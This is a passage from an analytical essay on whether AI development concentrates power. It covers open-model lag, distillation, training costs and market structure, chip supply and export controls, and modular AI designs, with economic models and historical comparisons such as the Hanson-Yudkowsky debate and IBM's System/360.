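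Epoch AI's earlier study, from October 2025, found an average lag of three months since January 2023. The increase from three months to four is small, and the first average covers nearly three years while the second covers five months. Newer results show longer lags on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months in cyber capability (October 2026). The cyber figure is for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

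*How far behind are open models?* found longer lags using a simpler method. For each of 17 benchmarks, the WeirdML team set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model reached each score. Open models were about four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks, and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't easily get. The lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

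The most likely explanation for the difference is that developers of open models train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, or adjust their models until they do well on those tests. Epoch gives a similar reason why its own figures may be too low. But other factors may exaggerate the lag on private tests. Testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and some hosts have bugs that could lower the models' scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have raised its models' scores. The true lag on private tests may therefore be shorter than eight to ten months, though the WeirdML team suspects that open models lag further behind on real-world work.

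Together, these results suggest that the best open models are roughly half a year behind the best closed ones, though the gap varies widely by skill. The figures measure the age of the closed models that today's open models match, not how long open models will take to match today's leaders. A model six months behind can still be very capable. According to Epoch, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

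### What keeps the gap open

Withholding a model is the surest defence against distillation, because rivals have no answers to copy. It also makes the measured lag smaller than the real one, since Epoch can score only models with enough public results. But a developer that withholds its best model gives up the income from selling access to it.

Developers that do sell access can hide part of what the model writes. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training another model. It admits that some companies still extracted the full reasoning, and it has since added further protections. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as such defences improve, according to Axios. But they could last, because a distilled model keeps the skills it has already learned when the original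 becomes harder to access.

Account checks are easier to get around. Anthropic bans fraudulent accounts and can demand proof of identity, but Uren describes an industry in China that sells access to American models. Its customers include students, programmers and hobbyists, so it would exist even if no AI company wanted to distil these models. Some resellers also record their customers' exchanges with the models and sell them to developers as training data. Uren expects American attempts to disrupt this market to have little effect.

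The law offers limited protection against distillation. US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June. Whether a model's answers count as trade secrets is also unsettled, and prosecutors would struggle to bring anyone in China to court. Just Security proposes putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, but notes that other Chinese companies have created new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. In mid-June the US government held back from listing more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. For part of June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Uren thinks these controls probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped almost everyone from using the models.

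Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on internet text, much of it without permission. This doesn't excuse fake accounts or stolen credit cards, but it makes it harder to argue that training a model on someone else's text is wrong in itself.

How far open models lag also depends on which companies choose to publish their weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024 but offered its Muse Spark model only as a service in April 2026, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing weights. If they and DeepSeek stopped, the lag could grow by almost a month every month, even if the three companies' private models kept up with the leading ones. The lag is therefore a good measure of what the public can download, but it may come to overstate the leading developer's advantage over its rivals.

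### When copying favours followers, and when it favours the owner

Followers gain most from copying when the leader sells broad access to its best model and they have enough skill and compute to train on its outputs. If one follower distils a strong model and publishes the improved weights, companies that could never have done the distillation themselves can use them too. This spreads the hosting and use of AI more than its development, because somebody still has to train each new model.

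Easy copying favours a model's owner when the owner can keep the weights secure and profit from running many copies itself, for example in its own research. Rivals then see only the finished products. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether AI is most valuable for work inside the company that made it or for selling answers to the public, which exposes the model to imitation.

An owner can also publish one model and keep a better one for itself. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on Epoch's index. Two days later it launched GPT-5, which scores 150.0, and kept that model's weights private.

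## Do the costs of training and running AI keep it in few hands?

Anyone who has a model's file can copy it for almost nothing, but a company first has to pay to develop the model, and running each copy takes chips. The development cost is the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a billion, so it favours large companies. The cost of chips rises roughly in line with use, so it is about the same per customer for small and large companies, unless chips are so scarce that only some companies can get them.

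### Why a high fixed cost favours a few producers

Suppose creating and improving a model costs $1 billion a year, and running it costs $50 a year per customer. A company with 10 million customers would have an average cost of $150 per customer, and a company with 100 million would have an average cost of $60. The larger company could profitably charge $70, a price at which the smaller one would go bankrupt. Economists call this an economy of scale. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) add that AI has large economies of scope, because a company can sell the same model for copyediting, planning holidays, checking code and giving health advice. Adapting the model to each use costs extra, but much less than the original training.

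Korinek and Vipra worry that these economies will lead to market tipping, in which a market with many competitors ends up with one or very few. Many digital platform markets tipped this way after the early 2000s. Several companies entered each market and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors could charge monopoly prices. Platforms also had strong network effects, so each user gained when others joined. Network effects are much weaker in AI, since one person gets little benefit when another joins ChatGPT. Data from users can improve a model, but it isn't the main source of progress.

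In 2024 the market was far from being dominated by one company. When Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead over every other model. A year later, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three 17 months after its founding. Many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs.

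Low prices are weak evidence that a market will stay competitive, though. If two developers sold identical models, each would undercut the other until the price fell to the $50 running cost, and neither would recover its $1 billion. One would eventually give up, and the other would then have a monopoly and could raise its price.

Korinek and Vipra's other concern is vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. Google designs its own AI chips, trains models on them and builds the models into Gmail and its search engine. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its exclusive supplier of cloud computing, then began developing competing models. Such companies could cut off a rival's supply of chips or its access to customers. But integration can also lower prices, for the reason Dai gave about merging monopolies, and it can add competition at another stage.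 Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. That estimate excludes Google's chips, which are a different type. Epoch AI counts all AI chips and puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at a little over 60 per cent, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest.

### What a leading model costs

Published figures for the cost of a model vary widely because they include different expenses. The narrowest figure covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. It also found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per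 cent of the cost of developing a model, and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent.

Before the final training run, developers test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on this work. For the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they used documents the companies published when listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

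| Company | Period | Spending on compute for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI's fixed cost of staying in the lead was therefore about ten times the cost of the training runs, not counting salaries. Spending has risen a great deal since. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that pays for serving customers, so it isn't all a fixed cost. In rough terms, a single leading training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and remaining a leading developer costs billions a year.

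### How many developers can the market support?

A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose customers spend a total of S a year on AI, whatever the price, and n identical companies each pay a fixed cost of F a year. The companies compete by deciding how much to supply, as in the economist Antoine Cournot's classic model. Each company then keeps a fraction 1/n of its revenue after paying its running costs. Its revenue is S/n, so it has S/n² left to cover the fixed cost. New companies enter until there is no profit left, which happens when

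S/n² = F, or n = √(S/F).

If market revenue (S) is $100 billion and each company's fixed cost (F) is $1 billion, the market can support ten companies. If F rises to $10 billion, it can support only about three. If S also grows to $1 trillion, the number returns to ten. The formula has a square root because a new competitor takes a share of the revenue and lowers everyone's profit margin. With F unchanged, revenue therefore has to quadruple for the number of companies to double.

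Ten equal companies would score 1,000 on the Herfindahl index, and three would score about 3,300. The American threshold for a highly concentrated market is 1,800. In this model, a market reaches that threshold when one company's fixed cost is about 3 per cent of the market's revenue. Korinek and Vipra also compared fixed costs with market size, but without the formula. They noted that rising investment was quickly reducing the number of companies a market of a given size could support, but that the market was growing too, and they couldn't tell whether investment or the market would grow faster.

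The model treats F as given, but companies partly choose it. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton argued that when customers will switch to a better or more famous product, a larger market makes it worth spending more on research or advertising. Rivals must match this spending or lose customers. If each company spends a fraction a of the whole market's revenue, then F = aS and n = 1/√a, however large the market becomes. If each spends 4 per cent, there will be five companies whether the market is worth $100 billion or $10 trillion.

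Sutton tested this idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Industries that advertised little, such as salt and sugar, could have many producers where the market was large, but those that advertised heavily tended to stay concentrated even there.

AI developers seem more like the heavily advertised brands, although they compete mainly through research. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Deep learning doesn't require these exact amounts. Each company spends partly because the others do, and because a better model attracts customers. The cost of a leading model is therefore partly a result of competition, which makes it less useful as a trait for predicting how that competition will turn out.

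### The case that followers can enter cheaply

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that training the world's best model is enormously expensive. They argue that the market also includes models slightly behind the best, which cost much less to train. As long as such models are available, the leader can charge monopoly prices only for what no cheaper model can do.

They give two technical reasons for expecting this to continue. The first is that better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast, they point out, a second company could have waited a few years and built a competing line for much less. Epoch AI found that chips' performance per dollar also rose by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. Together, these improvements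 cut the cost about 4.2-fold a year (2.8 × 1.49), close to the fourfold fall that others have estimated for models at GPT-4's level.

The second reason is that extra compute brings diminishing returns. A 2020 study that Goldstein and Salib cite found that a language model's average prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore have an error about 12 per cent higher than the leader's (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12). How much this matters depends on the task, because a small difference in prediction error can decide whether a model usually completes or fails a long piece of work.

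Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek. GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train, and less than two years later DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that the $5 million left out the cost of the research that made V3 so cheap to train. Goldstein and Salib replied that OpenAI's figure also left out research costs, and that others could now use DeepSeek's published methods without repeating the research.

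Denain and Wu's estimates partly test this reply. If followers can skip much of the experimentation, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. The estimates are also too uncertain to settle the question, since leaving MiniMax's video models out of its training runs would reduce its share to about 12 per cent. The totals support Goldstein and Salib more strongly. Even with failed experiments included, Z.ai spent about 4 per cent as much as OpenAI on research compute, and MiniMax about 3 per cent. Both companies entered the market at a small fraction of OpenAI's cost, though with weaker models.

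Goldstein and Salib are less convincing when they argue that even the leading developers' fixed costs are small compared with their revenue. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5, plus perhaps $5 billion for running OpenAI's models, with expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025, which would leave about $7 billion. But OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and a similar or larger bill in 2025, plus salaries, could have used up the rest. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge in a footnote that the leading developers lose money, which they say is mostly because these companies invest heavily in research and growth. In Sutton's account, that investment is part of the cost of staying in the lead.

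Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data will entrench the leading developers. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which depends more on good practice problems than on records of customers' chats. Models also differ in style and strengths, so some customers may pay for both Claude and ChatGPT. The two companies therefore don't have to cut their prices all the way to the running cost, which makes the ruinous price war between identical products less likely.

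Goldstein and Salib's conclusion covers only the market for general-purpose models. They leave out chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated, and say the effects of vertical integration are hard to predict. They also think AI companies could be powerful in a competitive market. In one scenario for 2045, they describe four companies as immensely powerful even though none of them could overcharge anyone. Each has revenue of $10 trillion a year but keeps only about 1 per cent as profit.

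### Cheaper training helps leaders too

Falling costs don't necessarily close the gap between large and small developers, because both benefit from them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can afford it. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the largest budgets reach new capabilities first.

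Suppose three developers have budgets of $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000, and costs fall fourfold a year. If a capability costs $1 billion today, the second developer can afford it in log 100 / log 4 ≈ 3.3 years and the third in 6.6 years. But by the time the second developer can afford it, the first can train a model that would cost $100 billion today. If the budgets stay the same, all three developers eventually get each capability, always in the same order.

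In practice, the largest developers have raised their budgets faster than others, which widens the gap. They also keep more of their methods secret than they used to. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues point out that secret methods spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs.

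The gap can close if performance reaches a ceiling. Computer programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer company gains almost nothing by spending more on the problem. But in contests such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better model may win nearly everything. The effect of falling costs on power therefore depends on what people use AI for. A shopkeeper may need only a cheap model to answer customers' emails, while a bank may need a model at least as good as the ones hackers use against it.

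In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top-of-the-range gaming chip, costing less than $2,500, could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. One model small enough for such a chip was EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025. It scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, close to the 75 per cent that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. But xAI's Grok 4, released the same month as EXAONE, scored 87 per cent. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so these models may lag further behind on practical work.

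Falling costs seem to have spread the use of AI further than its development. For example, the owner of a gaming computer can run EXAONE but couldn't have afforded to train it. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Over a similar period, the compute used to train leading language models grew about fivefold per year.

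Budgets alone don't explain how quickly followers catch up. If the cost of matching a given model falls fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget should need about 20 months to match the leader's current model. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) projected in July that Moonshot and Z.ai would each match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about nine months after its April release. This projection extrapolates from a few past models and could easily be wrong. If it is roughly right, these companies are also benefiting from distillation, published research or cheaper methods of their own. A small group with a much cheaper design could invalidate these estimates.

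### A free download still needs chips

Any number of people can use copies of the same weights at once, but a chip that is busy with one person's work isn't available for anyone else's. The chip's owner can refuse to rent it out, or can cut off a current customer. Chips are also easier to track than files. Inspectors can count them, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it takes up a lot of land and uses at least as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. Only a few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that manufacture them.

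All this makes it possible to deny people access to compute, which can't be done with weights once they are published. But it doesn't make the use of AI easy to monitor, since a satellite photograph may show a data centre but not which models are running inside it.

Kimi K3 illustrates the difference between having a model and being able to use it. It has 2.8 trillion weights and was by far the largest open-weight model when Moonshot announced it. From preliminary results, scaling01 calculated that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the leading American models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a company that downloads it gets a model fairly close to the frontier.

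Running K3 requires expensive hardware. Even at half a byte per weight, the model needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory. A top gaming chip has 32 gigabytes, so it would take 44 of them just to hold the weights. Eight data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes each would be enough, with a little memory left over for customers' requests. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so the cheapest practical setup would probably cost several hundred thousand dollars. Few households can afford this, but many universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies can.

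Most people would instead pay a hosting company, which can share the same chips among many customers. The fixed cost of becoming a host is tiny compared with the cost of training K3. If customers spent $100 million a year on K3 and each host had fixed costs of $1 million, the entry model would predict √100 = 10 hosts. A customer would still depend on a host, but could switch to another that runs the same model. Publishing the weights can therefore let many companies provide a model even when it is much too large for a home computer.

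High running costs also weaken the advantage that high training costs give large companies. In the earlier example, the average cost per customer was $60 for a company with 100 million customers and $150 for one with 10 million. If each customer instead used an AI agent that worked all day and cost $5,000 a year to run, the averages would be $5,010 and $5,100, a difference of less than 2 per cent. A smaller developer could survive in that market if it could get enough chips.

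Building a supply of chips also has a high fixed cost. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Developers can avoid this expense by renting from cloud companies, as MiniMax does for all of its research compute. Renting makes it easier to enter the market, but gives data centre owners influence over the developers who depend on them. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading AI developers, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's supplies have been growing faster than the total.

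### How many agents the world can run

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The two can grow at different rates because agents handle long documents and work histories, so their speed depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as on how many calculations it can do.

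In October, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once if they all used frontier models. The top of that range is close to the size of the American labour force. With efficient open models, the same memory could run billions. Even if one company had the best model, others with enough chips could run far more agents on slightly worse models. How much this would help them depends on the work. Many weaker agents can divide up a million customer enquiries, but they may all miss a software flaw that the best model can find.

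Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the number of tokens the world could generate was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. If both trends lasted a year, demand would roughly triple relative to supply. The two figures are hard to compare directly, and higher prices would discourage some demand. Epoch AI expected the price of the most capable AI to rise and everyday users to move to smaller models. Because small models are improving quickly, those users might not notice a decline. But the best models would increasingly go to whoever could pay the most, or to companies that kept their chips for their own use.

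### What export controls add

Governments can use the scarcity of chips to hold back other countries. In October 2022 the United States banned companies from selling Chinese organisations the chips most useful for AI, and restricted sales of chipmaking equipment. It tightened the rules a year later and has revised them several times since. Such controls are possible only because few companies make these products, and nobody could enforce a similar ban on model weights that anyone can download.

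Chinese companies responded to export controls by stockpiling equipment, and their government invested more in the domestic chip industry. Korinek and Vipra put China's latest state chip fund at $47.5 billion in 2024. The results so far are mixed. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. This compares two sites, not two countries, and doesn't measure how much of the gap is due to the controls. In the longer term, the controls might strengthen China's chip industry by guaranteeing it customers.

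The export controls didn't stop Moonshot from producing a model about five months behind the American frontier, but they may have done more to limit how many people could use it. Moonshot halted new K3 subscriptions, which fits this explanation, although a fast-growing company might have run short of computing capacity even without them. scaling01 notes that K3 reasons less efficiently than the leading American models, so it needs more computation for the same task. In a serious contest between the United States and China, how many copies each could run, and how fast, might matter more than a few months' difference in quality.

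Because K3's weights are public, these limits apply more to its developer, Moonshot, than to the model. An American cloud company can buy the chips that Moonshot can't, so it could run more copies of K3 than Moonshot can.

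## Do modular designs spread power among many developers?

A company that can't afford to train a leading model or fill a data centre could still make one part of an AI system, as long as it fits with other companies' parts. In a modular industry, many small companies can each improve one part and earn money from it. If every project has to build its whole system alone, the gains from a good idea stay with the project that had it.

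### Can different AIs share what they learn?

In blog posts from late 2008, Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated which one AI would resemble. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

Yudkowsky imagined two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of an apple and builds further ideas on it, so neither can use the other's ideas without translating them. Translation would be hard even if both AIs ran the same code, and much harder if they had different designs. A new AI could learn from raw examples with less effort than translation would take, especially as computing got cheaper. In 2008 nobody could buy ready-made learned content and plug it into a new chess program.

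Yudkowsky thought the same barrier would keep AIs from trading improvements to their code. An AI that could improve itself would therefore keep its gains and build on them, and one project could outgrow all the others. He allowed for some exceptions, including AIs whose makers had built them on one design so that they could share improvements, and a few general algorithms useful to everyone.

Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies start out in many styles, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converge on one. Engineers learn what works, a popular approach attracts more users and suppliers, and companies then compete over small variations. Companies that share a standard can build on each other's improvements instead of making every improvement alone. Hanson therefore expected AI's gains to spread through an economy of suppliers and customers.

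Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of the mechanism. Hanson had listed factors that affect how far the winner of a technological contest gets ahead. Shared standards narrow the lead because they help competitors understand and copy each other's work. Buying parts from one another also narrows it, since the winner's success then benefits the competitors that supply it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added that competitors with very different designs would differ more in performance. They disagreed mainly about whether AI designs would become similar.

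Yudkowsky also argued that AIs could trade improvements with each other but not with people, because nobody can install an improved algorithm in a human brain. If he is right, modular designs might spread power among many AIs and their owners while everyone else loses influence.

### Scoring the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective posted on the forum LessWrong, scored the predictions by whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened. It rated Yudkowsky higher on Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts by hand. Hanson had found Cyc promising, while Yudkowsky had called most of it bogus, and today's language models don't use it. The retrospective also gave Yudkowsky some credit for expecting AI to arrive before brain emulations.

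Hanson did better on three other predictions. Nearly all leading language models now use variants of one design, the transformer, so an improvement to one model often works in others. The retrospective also favored his prediction about learned content, because engineers can adapt a language model to handle images or use one network's output as the input for many other tasks. Finally, progress depended more on computing power than Yudkowsky had expected. Overall, the retrospective judged that Hanson had done a little better than Yudkowsky.

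Some readers would have given the point on learned content to Yudkowsky. They noted that developers mostly train each new model without reusing the old one, and that the retrospective's best examples of sharing involved networks with a common ancestor. A later reviewer compared vague predictions to astrology because people could still argue about how to score them years later. The score is also weak evidence about whose method was better, since one side had to win at least three of the five predictions, and the two predictions about sharing overlap.

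Hanson was also partly right for the wrong reason. He expected developers to share content of the kind Cyc was collecting, and he called the idea that raw data and the right architecture would be enough for human-level intelligence "pure fantasy". Developers took an approach much closer to the one he dismissed than to Cyc's. But their data consisted largely of human writing, which supports his view that an AI would need to inherit a great deal of human knowledge.

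Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions each fit a different group of companies. A firm that makes a medical chatbot can download a trained model, which is the kind of ready-made content that Yudkowsky couldn't find in 2008. The leading developers still train their own models. They borrow published methods, or a rival's answers through distillation, more than they borrow pieces of each other's networks. Sharing, like falling costs, has therefore spread the use of AI further than its development. Hanson noted in *Foom Update* (2022) that the best systems weren't much better than the second and third best. Shared designs would help explain this, but so would falling training costs and employees who change jobs.

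### Translating between networks

Researchers have since tested something close to Yudkowsky's apple example. If separately trained networks stored concepts in the same form, translating between them would be easy, and a 2024 paper proposed that large models are converging on a common form. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, checked how much of the apparent similarity was due to chance. They shuffled the data so that one model's record of an apple might be paired with another's record of a lorry, then measured the similarity again. Larger models still scored higher, partly because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A larger model has more layers and therefore more chances of a lucky match.

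Once Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still placed the same items close together, but not necessarily at the same distances. Two models might both place apples near pears, for example, but one might place them nearer than the other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the original paper claimed a very strong kind of agreement but had evidence only for a much weaker kind.

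This much agreement isn't enough to move a piece of one network into another, but a trained translator can pass information between two networks. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) found that different language models did better when they exchanged internal states than when they exchanged text. In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models different parts of the evidence for a question and trained a small network to convert one model's stored internal states into a form the other could use. Across 45 combinations of test and model pair, this method scored 52.4 on average, compared with 48.9 for text, and was 6.8 times as fast. Text was better on one of the five tests.

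These translators carry what a model has just read, not the skills it learned in training. Liu and colleagues' method also needs access to the internals of both models, so a developer that keeps its weights private can refuse to take part. If each pair of models needed a translator in each direction, 20 models would need 20 × 19 = 380 translators. Models that communicate in plain text need no translators, and Liu and colleagues report that agents in real use coordinate only in natural language. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) points out that copies of one model can share internal states without a translator. An organisation that runs only one model may therefore have a small advantage over a mixed group of agents.

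### Which parts of an AI system can people trade?

The most common tradable part of a language model is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for a task. In the usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original or "base" weights stay fixed. If one layer's weights form a table W with d rows and d columns, the adapter adds the product of two thin tables, B with r columns and A with r rows, so the layer uses

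W + BA.

With d = 2,048 and r = 16, the adapter has 2 × 2,048 × 16 = 65,536 numbers for that layer, a sixty-fourth of the 4.2 million in W. *Heirloom* (2026), a paper on personalising the models in phones, describes a 35-megabyte adapter for a base with 1.7 billion weights. The adapter is about 1 per cent of the base's size, and one base can work with many adapters. A hospital or a hobbyist could make an adapter even if they couldn't afford to train a base model.

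Makers of adapters depend on the maker of the base model. According to *Cross-LoRA* (2025), an adapter works only with the model it was made for, and its owner must retrain it or throw it away when a new base replaces that model. In one upgrade that *Heirloom* studied, the new base had fewer layers, most of which worked differently, and a differently numbered vocabulary. *ReLoRA* (2026) found that an old adapter sometimes still worked fairly well on an updated base, depending on what the update had changed. Retraining every adapter is more reliable, but it is expensive and delays new services.

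Researchers are trying to make adapters easier to move between base models. *Cross-LoRA* converts an adapter mathematically, without new training, and *GRAFT* (2026) uses an adapter from one model as a starting point for training on another. If such methods become reliable, adapter makers could switch to a rival's base more easily, and the original base maker would lose some of its influence over them. Adapter makers are already safer with an open-weight base, because its maker can't take back a version they have downloaded, but their products will fall behind if they never upgrade.

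People can also merge models by averaging their weights. This often works if both models started as copies of the same base model, but usually fails if they were trained separately from scratch. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so two networks can do the same calculation with their units arranged differently. Unit 17 may respond to French verbs in one network and to dates in the other, and the average of the two may be useless for both. Merging therefore lets many people combine their work, but usually only if they all started from the same base model.

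Mixture of experts is a way to save computation inside a single model, though the name suggests a market in specialists. Some layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 256 experts in most of its layers and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always active. The developer trains the router and all the experts together, and an expert rarely corresponds to a subject that a person would recognise. When the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious link between experts and topics such as biology or philosophy, so it had no biology expert that it could sell separately. FlexOlmo, a 2025 design from the Allen Institute for AI, is closer to a market because organisations can train experts on their own data and add or withdraw them later, although they all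 have to build on the same public model.

AI systems are much more modular outside the trained network. A model can use a search engine, a calculator or a company's database by writing a request in an agreed format. Anthropic introduced one such format, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024, and Google introduced a protocol for communication between agents in 2025. Connecting 10 applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate connectors without a standard, but only 110 if they share one, because each application and each tool then needs a single connector. A standard also lets a small company sell a tool to the users of every compatible model, and lets customers change models without rebuilding their tools.

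### Many services or one large model?

The engineer Eric Drexler expected this kind of modularity to go much further. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people want AI to perform tasks, and that a system built to translate documents doesn't also need to be able to run a company. AI research is also a collection of tasks, so specialised services could automate it too. Together, these services could do everything a single all-purpose agent could, including developing new services. Drexler was mainly concerned with safety, and argued that independent suppliers could test and criticise each other's systems, a check that would be weaker if one agent did everything.

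The report also gives a reason to expect concentration. Drexler expected central learning from pooled experience to dominate, and used self-driving cars as his example. If N cars send their data to one developer, the developer gathers experience N times as fast as it would from a single car and can spread the cost of training over all N. By the same logic, a company with a million cars collects as much driving data in a day as a company with 10,000 cars collects in 100 days. So even if every task had a separate service, each service could still have only one strong supplier.

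In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson discussed the report and argued that the outcome depends on how many tasks it is efficient for one system to do together, much as a company's size depends on what is cheaper to make than to buy. Rohin Shah thought a single system would eventually do better at most tasks. In vision and language, networks that learned a whole task at once had already beaten systems engineers had assembled from parts. Hanson replied that people have long overestimated how easy it is to build huge companies and huge unstructured programs, and that even the best learning systems contain a lot of structure.

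Shah's expectation has held up well for the central model. One language model now does work that might have gone to many specialised suppliers, because of the economies of scope that Korinek and Vipra describe. Drexler's picture better fits the products around the model, since developers still combine it with search, databases and other tools. Today's AI industry therefore has many small components attached to a few very large models.

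### IBM's two modular computers

Computers went through a similar change after 1964. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School give the best-known account in *Design Rules* (2000). IBM had been selling several lines of computers that couldn't run each other's software, so customers who outgrew one machine often had to rewrite their programs. When IBM designed the System/360, its architects first set rules for how the parts would work together. Separate teams could then design processors, disk drives and printers without consulting each other, as long as they followed the rules.

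Baldwin and Clark argue that modularity makes experiments more valuable. Suppose IBM redesigns the processor and the disk drive, and each redesign is equally likely to make its part one point better or one point worse. If the parts depend on each other, IBM has to accept or reject both redesigns together. It gains two points if both succeed, which happens one time in four, and nothing otherwise, so its average gain is half a point. If the parts are independent, IBM can keep each success and discard each failure, for an average gain of half a point per part, or one point in total. In Baldwin and Clark's model, where results follow a bell curve, splitting a design into n equal parts multiplies the expected gain by √n. A design with 25 parts therefore gains five times as much, before subtracting the cost of working out the rules.

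Outsiders could use the same rules. In the late 1960s, engineers left IBM for companies that made cheaper disk and tape drives for its machines. Gene Amdahl, one of the System/360's chief architects, founded a company in 1970 that later sold compatible processors. Baldwin and Clark trace a large cluster of computer companies back to these beginnings. Another cause was that IBM began to sell software separately in 1969, under pressure from an antitrust case. IBM still dominated the market for large computers, partly because it controlled the rules and its rivals had to adapt whenever it changed them.

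IBM gave up much of that control with its 1981 personal computer. To get the machine to market quickly, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which kept the right to sell the system to others. IBM also published most of the technical details. The main obstacle for imitators was a small copyrighted program that connected the operating system to the hardware. Compaq wrote its own version and began selling a compatible computer in 1983, and hundreds of other companies followed.

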